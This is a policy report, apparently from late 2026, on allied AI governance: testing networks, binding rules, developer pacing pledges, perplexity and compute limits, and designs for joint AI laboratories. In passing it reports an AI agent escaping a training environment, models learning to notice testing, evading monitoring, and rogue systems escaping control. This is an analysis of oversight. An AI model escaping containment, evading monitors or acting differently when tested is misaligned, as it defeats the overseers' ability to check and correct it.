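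A common inspectorate would give the partners their own people inside the companies. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors, so Italians may examine a German bank's books. To do the same for AI, the United States would have to pass legislation giving foreign inspectors access to some of the country's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access could leak them. But this is the only one of these arrangements under which allies would not depend on what the US government chose to tell them. The partners could reasonably start by attaching a few vetted allied inspectors to American-led teams and using mutual recognition for the tests.

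### What exists, and what is binding

The nearest thing to a common testing body is a network of government institutes. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its members first tested one of Meta's Llama models together, to see whether institutes in different countries would get the same results from the same tests. Later exercises tested performance across languages, and then whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Mutual recognition would depend on this kind of work, since no regulator should accept a foreign result that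 it could not reproduce. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and a bad result has no legal effect.

The EU has the most complete binding rules. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do most of the testing themselves, though, and need no approval before launching a model.

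| Rule or body | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Operating, voluntary | None | None |
| US federal pre-release testing | Voluntary | None | None |
| US export controls | Binding | Obey the Commerce Department's restrictions on foreign access | Can cut off foreigners, and in practice everyone |
| EU AI Act | Binding on models on the EU market | Evaluate, reduce risks, secure weights, report incidents | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU |
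| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require outside safety auditors, according to the California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The states can fine a company for hiding what it does, but they cannot stop it from launching a model.

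Congress is considering three larger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of them is law, so allied governments that want a say should lobby now for a clause that lets the new regulator share results with their institutes and act on the institutes' findings.

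### What the developers have promised

American AI developers, who faced little binding domestic law, spent much of 2026 making statements about slowing down. In June, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on AI's effects, argued that the world had no tools to control the pace of AI research that AI itself was speeding up. The institute also offered to slow down, but the offer committed Anthropic to nothing until others acted.

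More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. It does not ask any company to slow down now, and its signatories made no commitments by signing. They agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one Google signatory who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

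The first real commitment came in September, when Anthropic promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Amodei also called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law restricts such agreements. He proposed trying to coordinate with authoritarian states as well.

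Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI had clear reasons not to slow down earlier. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and AI stocks fell after the September announcements. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic".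 She suggested holding companies responsible for the risks their technology poses, and restricting data centres' access to electricity and water. Governments could do either without waiting for the developers to agree.

Both companies have nonetheless accepted delays. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares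 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The wait would briefly interrupt recursive self-improvement and give evaluators time to examine the model. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). A waiting period is one of the easier rules to write into several countries' laws, because they don't have to agree on how capable a model is. Inspectors would need access to the company's records, however, since outsiders can't see which model wrote the code for the next one.

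### Perplexity as a speed limit

A limit on the rate of progress needs a measure of progress. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Frontier models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. If a model gives the token that actually comes next the probability pᵢ, its average loss over N tokens is

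L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always hesitated between four equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and Pachocki regards the score as the closest thing to a general measure of intelligence that does not depend on what anyone thought to test.

He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the L above) of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models to get better at noticing when somebody is testing them. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want every developer to accept limits on how far AI may exceed people,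 with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. But nobody has yet committed to stop at any particular number, and as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he nonetheless finds loss inadequate as a limit because it measures only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and it can become far more capable while its loss hardly changes. The figures below, which Faisal takes from Kaplan's article, compare OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version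 of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

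The other worry is that developers could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would pass any limit because it gives some real text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but catching subtler ones would require people who can read the training code and data. Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A third party could probably fix this by testing every developer's models on the same hidden texts and measuring the loss per character.

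A perplexity limit could still be useful even though, as the objections show, AI capabilities would continue to improve under it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the best models improved overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single rule. Larsen and colleagues favour the limit on balance, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that capabilities would then jump when the limit was lifted or broken.

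Kaplan would also track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants auditors inside the companies to confirm the numbers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring effort by having companies log what all their chips are doing and publish audited totals. In its example, pacing cuts the share of compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. Governments may find this easier to adopt because they have experience auditing how firms use resources but little experience judging loss curves. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and much safety research also makes models more capable.

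### Who writes the rules, and who controls the auditors

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the technology's standards and pace. He also opposed a waiver from competition law that would allow this. Gomez is a competitor, but a government in Ottawa or Paris has the same complaint. The exchange about perplexity in November and December supports his point, since the people debating where the whole industry should stop were employees of two companies in San Francisco.

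Amodei's plan offers a partial answer, since he wants democratic governments to support the coordination and make resident evaluators compulsory. The state legislators who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois laws offer another. According to the California Senate, they want developers to negotiate an independently verified pacing agreement at once, without replacing state, federal or international action. Speed is the best argument for letting companies begin, because Congress has passed nothing. A cap on the most capable models also holds back the leaders and gives companies like Cohere time to catch up.

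Neither answer gives any other country a vote. Governments could change that by attaching conditions to the waiver. It would cover only safety limits and expire after a year or two, and the companies would have to negotiate with allied regulators present and publish the result. If Washington refused, the EU could still write the agreed limits into its rules for access to the European market, and improve on them.

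Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a narrower criticism, telling Huamani and Chan that independent auditors would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until the companies made their commitments firm and public. She also warned that regulation will have less force without scientifically valid tests. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the comparison supports Tabassi's criticism. Bank supervisors answer to the state and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement at any time.

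He would presumably reply that he has asked governments to require the practice, and that starting now teaches everyone how to do it. That reply is fair but incomplete. To meet Tabassi's objection, evaluators need a legal right of access, funding from outside the company they examine, and permission to report to a regulator without the company's approval. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would at least work for the government.

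### Signs that oversight is failing

Some warning signs would be visible to a partner government, even one with no inspectors of its own:

- Testers get a model after customers do, or so shortly before that they could not delay it.
- Evaluators see finished products but have no access to internal models, versions with the safeguards removed, or the training process.
- Victims discover incidents before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.
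- Fewer new models cross the compute threshold each year while their capabilities keep rising.
- A company chooses its evaluators, can dismiss them, or edits what they publish.
- Developers meet the agreed limit on loss while their scores on other tests climb as fast as ever.
- No model ever fails, or each one that fails gets a waiver.
- The host government blocks or clears models without publishing its reasons, and its allies learn of the decision when their access stops.

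## Choosing how to build AI together

A joint project would cost its members far more than adopting common rules. They would first have to agree on what the system is for, because a laboratory that studies how to contain dangerous AI needs different staff, customers and levels of secrecy from one that sells software to banks.

The designs differ on how to build AI together. In 2023 Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories to work on defence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. MacAskill's project would also be a monopoly, but would hire existing companies. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for bridge powers, without the United States or China. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private company. *Building CERN for AI*,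 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European research institution.

| Design | What members share | Who pays | Who does the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Findings, some compute and funding | Mostly governments | Several independent non-profit laboratories | Defences against rogue AI |
| MAGIC | One secure facility and its benefits | Member states | Scientists at the facility | AGI that is safe by design, with everyone else barred |
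| MacAskill's project | Ownership, data centres, models | Governments, plus private buyers of shares | One or more companies under contract | AGI, then superintelligence, well ahead of any rival |
| Oxford blueprint | Compute, researchers, data, licences | Bridge powers, partly in kind | A few core facilities | Frontier models that nobody can withhold from members |
| Airbus for AI | Basic training, compute, a brand and a product | Governments as investors and customers | National laboratories and companies | Models that sell |
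| CERN for AI | Compute, researchers, a research agenda | EU states and close partners | A public research institution | Trustworthy frontier research |

### One laboratory or several

Bengio's laboratories would look for ways to protect people from rogue AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. He expects defenders to need AI at least as capable as the attacker's, so the laboratories would have to work at the frontier even though they would have little to sell.

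He wants several laboratories because research goes faster when groups try different approaches and share the results. The advances that began modern deep learning came from just a few laboratories working this way. Having several is also a safeguard, because if one builds a system that escapes control, the others have AI of similar strength to oppose it. This works only if defence can keep up with attack. Each extra laboratory is also another place where the accident could happen, so fewer would be safer if a single escaped system could do irreversible damage before anyone reacted.

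Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, because Bengio fears that a government would use the results against other countries or its own opposition. He distrusts companies because their investors would want growth. A company would keep its discoveries from the other laboratories and would favour AI that acts on its own, which sells better than safer AI that cannot act on its own. The participating democracies would therefore agree on what the money may not be spent on. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work and set safety standards. The laboratories would keep defensive methods secret but share safe by-products, for instance in medicine, with universities and companies. Their independence would protect them from political orders, but a government could still stop paying, which is a serious threat because frontier compute is so expensive.

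Hausenloy and colleagues object to testing models only after training, because a model may become dangerous during training. Under their proposal, only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could train models above a compute threshold, and member states would require cloud companies to block anyone else's training runs above it. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them safe by design. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and have no internet connection. Staff would accept background checks, secrecy agreements and a ban on similar work after they left. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, which all members would receive.

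Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law now presumes systemic risk. This would outlaw much ordinary commercial training today, and they expected the threshold to fall further as algorithms improved. They concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), explains that a global cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without racing. The cap is indispensable because a laboratory that stops whenever it cannot prove safety will soon fall behind competitors that carry on. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address how to get the world to agree to a moratorium.

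MacAskill gets to a monopoly by a different route, outspending everyone else. In his Forethought note, the members contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That spending would buy the lead they need to pause. Governments can also guarantee to buy chips years ahead, which would make it safer for manufacturers to expand, and can commission power stations or waive planning rules. He thinks they should start fairly soon, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

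Contracting avoids the hardest part of starting a laboratory because the teams already exist. But the members would own models that only the contractor's staff fully understood, and a government that fell out with the contractor could not easily replace it. MacAskill admits that his plan would bring AGI sooner, and he would accept that in exchange for the ability to stop and start. That exchange is risky because the acceleration is certain and would come first, while any pause would depend mainly on whether the United States, with most of the votes, wanted one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how control over compute could help to carry out four scenarios, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

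### Five arguments for the bridge powers

Monopolies require US participation. The Oxford blueprint is for countries that cannot count on the United States. In it, Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries can build frontier models together, and they give five arguments of uneven strength.

**Compute.** Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users, so it makes sense for countries to train models together and run them at home. Europe already has Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and plans much larger "gigafactories". But according to October 2025 data used by Abecassis and colleagues, the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), less than a tenth of the American total. The chips for the new sites would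 also be mostly American, so the US government could still delay the project.

**Talent.** Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people under the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar and found that 87 either work outside the United States and China or were born outside them. A Canadian who has spent ten years at OpenAI in San Francisco would therefore count as talent that Canada might attract back. Citation counts also favor long careers in open publication, while the leading companies now keep their most useful methods secret. The figure shows that the two superpowers did not produce most of the field's famous scientists. But a new laboratory would need to know how many engineers with recent experience of large training runs would move to Paris or Seoul, and the figure is little evidence of that.

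**Data.** Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write, label and correct examples, and members could share that cost. They could also contribute data that their industries and public services hold. This would save money but not give them much of a lead, because American companies can pay experts too.

**Research bets.** The partnership would look for ways to build highly capable AI without matching American spending. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money. But the research can fail, and if it succeeds, a company with ten times the compute can copy it.

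**Reliability.** Banks, hospitals and ministries hesitate to depend on AI that they cannot control or trust. Countries with strong courts and data protection could sell them AI that is better on both counts. This may be the best of the five arguments, because a supplier can win such customers without having the most capable model.

Abecassis and colleagues also explain why members should not just download free models. The licences can restrict military and commercial uses, and governments may stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. They rightly add that even a project that fell short would leave behind trained people, good data and useful infrastructure. But they also write that only models competitive with the frontier would make members less vulnerable. If so, a project that fell short could be respectable industrial policy and still leave its members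 as dependent as before.

### A company like Airbus

Airbus appeals to politicians as a model because it succeeded. In the late 1960s, European aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, combined theirs. Governments paid for development and promised a market. According to Tan and colleagues, France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) notes that Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer.

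Tan and colleagues propose doing the same with existing laboratories and companies. Each country would nominate one, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or the public institute RIKEN in Japan. The joint company would do the initial, most expensive stage of training, pool compute, and sell through a single interface. National partners would then adapt the models to their languages and run them in local data centres.

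Their plan is more commercial than the others and starts smaller. Ten people would spend three months building a first product from existing open models, with about $150,000 of computing time, rather than beginning with a $2 billion frontier model. They prefer four laboratories to twenty, with no permanent national quotas and a planned shutdown if the company misses its milestones. They worry more about customers than about science, with reason, since Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market.

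The comparison with aircraft fails mainly because aircraft change slowly. Boeing's 747 cost the equivalent of $10–20 billion to develop, which is comparable to a large AI data centre, but Boeing delivered 747s for more than fifty years. A frontier model can lose its lead within months. Airbus delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. Its governments could be patient because the aircraft it had to match changed little in that time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix. They also note there that airlines were few and often state-owned, so a government could more or less order one to buy European, whereas hundreds of millions of people choose their own AI, and many will choose the best one.

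Governments still control one large market, their own offices. If ten countries committed to buying the company's models for their tax authorities, schools and health services, it would have some of the government demand that Airbus had. Without that commitment, I expect the Airbus plan would produce good models that few people use. Tan and colleagues say this has already happened to Europe's publicly funded models.

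### A laboratory like CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford to build the largest accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. The arrangement has lasted through seventy years of changing governments. It also brought European physicists home from America, a result AI planners would like to repeat. CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was approved in 1994 and produced its first beam 14 years later.

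Particle physics has no commercial race, so a delay of several years did CERN little harm, and its founding convention could require it to publish its findings and stay out of military work. AI discoveries, however, are immediately valuable to companies and armies. A "CERN for AI" that published everything would give free research to American and Chinese developers, who have more chips to exploit it. If it kept its research secret, it would lose much of what makes CERN attractive to scientists and easy for governments to agree on.

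CFG's plan keeps the name but changes much else. The founding members would be states in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would keep ultimate control, and two expert boards would advise on the institution's mission and on how it scales up and deploys its systems. Tiers of membership would let more countries join later without giving them all access to the sensitive work. CFG recommends making the institution an EU "joint undertaking", the kind of body that already runs Europe's shared supercomputers. This is practical because member states know how to set one up and would not need a new treaty.

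### What has started

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The initiative will create a joint research laboratory using public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

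EFAI is a non-profit, open laboratory that will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world (Le Fil IA, *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI*, 2026). It is therefore closer to CERN than to Airbus. Its search for a different kind of AI may not succeed, and it would not give Europe a replacement for Claude or GPT in the next year or two.

The laboratory is eight months behind schedule, which is normal for a project involving seven governments but a long delay in AI development. It appears to be the European Frontier AI initiative. In January, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the initiative was due to launch in late March. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funding, location and leadership were still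 undecided.

Several other European programmes share some of the same aims:

- RAISE, a virtual EU research institute, will spend €600 million from the EU's research budget on computing time in the gigafactories, according to EUbusiness. It will coordinate researchers and data across member states, without a single laboratory.
- The EU opened a call for seven gigafactories in July 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). These are data centres and will not build models themselves.
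- Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*.
- Germany is paying for a contest. Its innovation agency has €125 million to start frontier laboratories anywhere in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Up to ten teams compete for as much as €25 million each, and after two years the agency will back up to three survivors to raise up to €1 billion apiece, as set out in SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*.
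- Eight large European companies pledged in December to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

The German contest is worth watching because it takes the opposite approach to pooling. One government can move quickly and drop the teams that do badly, while a partnership of seven states would find it awkward to drop a member's team. The contest's drawback is scale, since the remaining teams must find most of their money elsewhere. Outside Europe, nothing resembling MAGIC or MacAskill's project has begun.

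### What the money would buy

It is possible to estimate roughly what these sums could train. The compute in a training run is

C = N × F × u × t

where N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose that u is 0.4 and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Newer chips manage about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and need about 2 kilowatts each, counting cooling and networking.

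The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, enough to power some 500,000 of the newer chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a site that size at $50–60 billion in August 2025. Le Fil IA puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, but AI agents write that site's articles, so the figure needs confirmation. Abecassis and colleagues put the gigafactories at 100,000 chips each, with more than €20 billion in EU commitments altogether.

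| Resource | Chips | Largest 90-day run | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's computing time | 11,400 (H100 class) | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2027–28 |
| One EU gigafactory, about 200 megawatts | 100,000 (newer) | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2028–29 |
| €20 billion spent on a single site, about 400 megawatts | 200,000 (newer) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2029 |
| A gigawatt site, $50–60 billion | 500,000 (newer) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Now, in the United States |

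The dates are guesses that allow about two years for construction after the EU chooses its sites. Abecassis and colleagues expected gigafactories by 2027, which looks optimistic now that the call for bids opened only in July 2026.

EFAI could do about a hundredth as much training computation as a gigawatt site. But Faisal reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and EFAI could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about eight months if it did nothing else. At the price Tan and colleagues assume, around $1.50 per chip-hour, the computing time would cost roughly $100 million, which seven governments can afford.

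They would not know how to train a model like Claude with 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic learned this through years of experiments, most of them unpublished, and a newcomer would need compute for its own failed experiments as well as for the final run. Spending the whole allocation on one attempt would be reckless. EFAI's budget would probably be better spent on many smaller experiments with new methods, as its founders say they intend, but presenting that work to voters as independence from American AI would be a mistake.

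The gigafactories offer more, if governments are willing to concentrate them. Seven sites in seven countries, each with its own owners and customers, will not work as one large computer. Developers can spread a training run across distant sites, but Abecassis and colleagues concede that concentrated compute still has some advantage. Each government will want its own site for the jobs and prestige. A joint project would need at least two or three sites to commit most of their capacity for months at a time, and they should agree to this before they sign contracts with other users.

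### Whether latecomers can catch up

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the hardware for the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. On those figures, €20 billion would be enough for Europe to match the leading cluster in 2028. But the projections were extrapolated from past trends, and costs at the frontier have risen faster. Even excluding buildings and power supply, a gigawatt site costs several times their 2026 figure for cluster hardware. In their notes, they also mention a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

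The record of rich latecomers is discouraging too. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht points out that xAI now rents its compute to Anthropic and that Meta's laboratory remains in turmoil, although both companies could outspend any European ministry. He still thinks middle powers may have to compete, because the frontier matters so much and America is so unpredictable, but he says they would have to use methods that are known to work. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". EFAI's interest in untried architectures would fail that standard. The standard seems too harsh for a laboratory with €1 billion, which would certainly lose a contest of scale but might discover something by trying a new approach.

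The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that economies of scale will probably keep frontier development in a few hands, and that full self-sufficiency is too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. This is a good argument against each country building everything at home, but a weaker one against a partnership, which exists to obtain those economies of scale.

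Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem. Abecassis and colleagues write that once AI can match the best human researchers, the leaders will probably pull further ahead. They use this to argue for hurrying, but hurrying may not be enough, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and a project that opens in 2027 will start without comparable tools of its own. The project could rent American models to help with its research, but it would then depend on them for the work meant to end that dependence.

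If bridge powers concentrate the money they have already committed, they could probably build models by the end of the decade that match what American companies had a year or two earlier. Staying level with those companies would take tens of billions of dollars a year, or an agreement that slowed the leaders down. The lesser goal is still worth having for many purposes, since a tax office or hospital could work with last year's model if its supplier cut it off. But governments should not rely on a joint project for cyberdefence, because an older model would not be enough against attackers using this year's.

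### Objections and replies

Critics of joint projects usually object first to delay. EFAI is a recent example, and Tan and colleagues add older ones, such as the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellite system, which suffered from wavering budgets and quarrels between governments. Starting with existing laboratories and open models would help, as would hiring a company that already has a team. Both approaches work better for building a product than for building frontier models, because construction and chip deliveries for frontier models take years no matter how quickly the members agree.

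Bureaucracy is more within the members' control. Each government will want contracts for its own companies, and a laboratory that has to satisfy seven ministries will not change direction quickly. Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers run the project under the supervision of member states, and Tan and colleagues would let the managers make commercial decisions based on customers' needs. Governments have promised such freedom before and taken it back when a factory was at risk. A better test of whether they mean it is whether they will write down in advance what would make them close the laboratory. If they will not, they probably will not let its managers close a failing division either.

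A joint project might also become another competitor in the race to build highly capable AI. MAGIC and MacAskill's project would avoid this if the bans on outside training hold, and Bengio would forbid his laboratories to seek dominance. The bridge powers' project has no such safeguard. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract the best researchers and so push others to behave better, but OpenAI and Anthropic both began with similar hopes and still joined the race. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that a publicly backed laboratory would escape the pressure to "release or perish". That is plausible while the laboratory has no customers, but less so once ministers want visible results from their funding.

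An open laboratory could speed up the companies with the most chips if it found a much more efficient method and published it. This danger is more likely than European models pushing competitors to go faster, because Europe is currently too far behind. Members could reduce the risk by reviewing such results before publication and by accepting for their own laboratory whatever tests and pacing limits they ask of others. If they didn't accept those limits, it would be hard to demand restraint from China or companies in San Francisco.

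Finally, more partners mean more people who could leak secrets or steal weights. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that the Manhattan Project kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946 with as many as 130,000 people working on it. But Soviet spies learned what the public did not. Britain had vetted Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies, who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. Some of the other spies were Americans, so excluding allies would not have solved the problem, but working together meant that each country's security also depended on its partners' vetting.

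The usual remedy is to let many countries join but allow only a few to see the sensitive work, as both MAGIC and CFG propose. This makes recruiting harder because the scientists these projects hope to attract come from all over the world, and many want to publish. EFAI can postpone the problem because an open laboratory has little worth stealing. If it succeeds, though, it will eventually produce something its members do not want to give away, and they would do better to decide now who could see it than to argue after the discovery.

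## Dividing votes, money and benefits

Governments that jointly fund an AI system have to agree on who controls it and who keeps the profits. Most plans for joint projects leave this to later negotiation. The exception is MacAskill's Forethought note, which sets percentages for votes and ownership. Much of its proposed structure comes from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run the first global network of communications satellites.

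### Intelsat's bargain

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the satellite network with other nations. Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's quota set its share of the costs, votes and returns. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The quotas reflected estimated telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the negotiators also counted long domestic calls, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

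The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But on fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the choice of satellite, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes, which those three countries could supply. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

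Newcomers could hold at most 17% in total, and everyone else's quota shrank proportionally as they joined. The American share could not fall below 50.6%.

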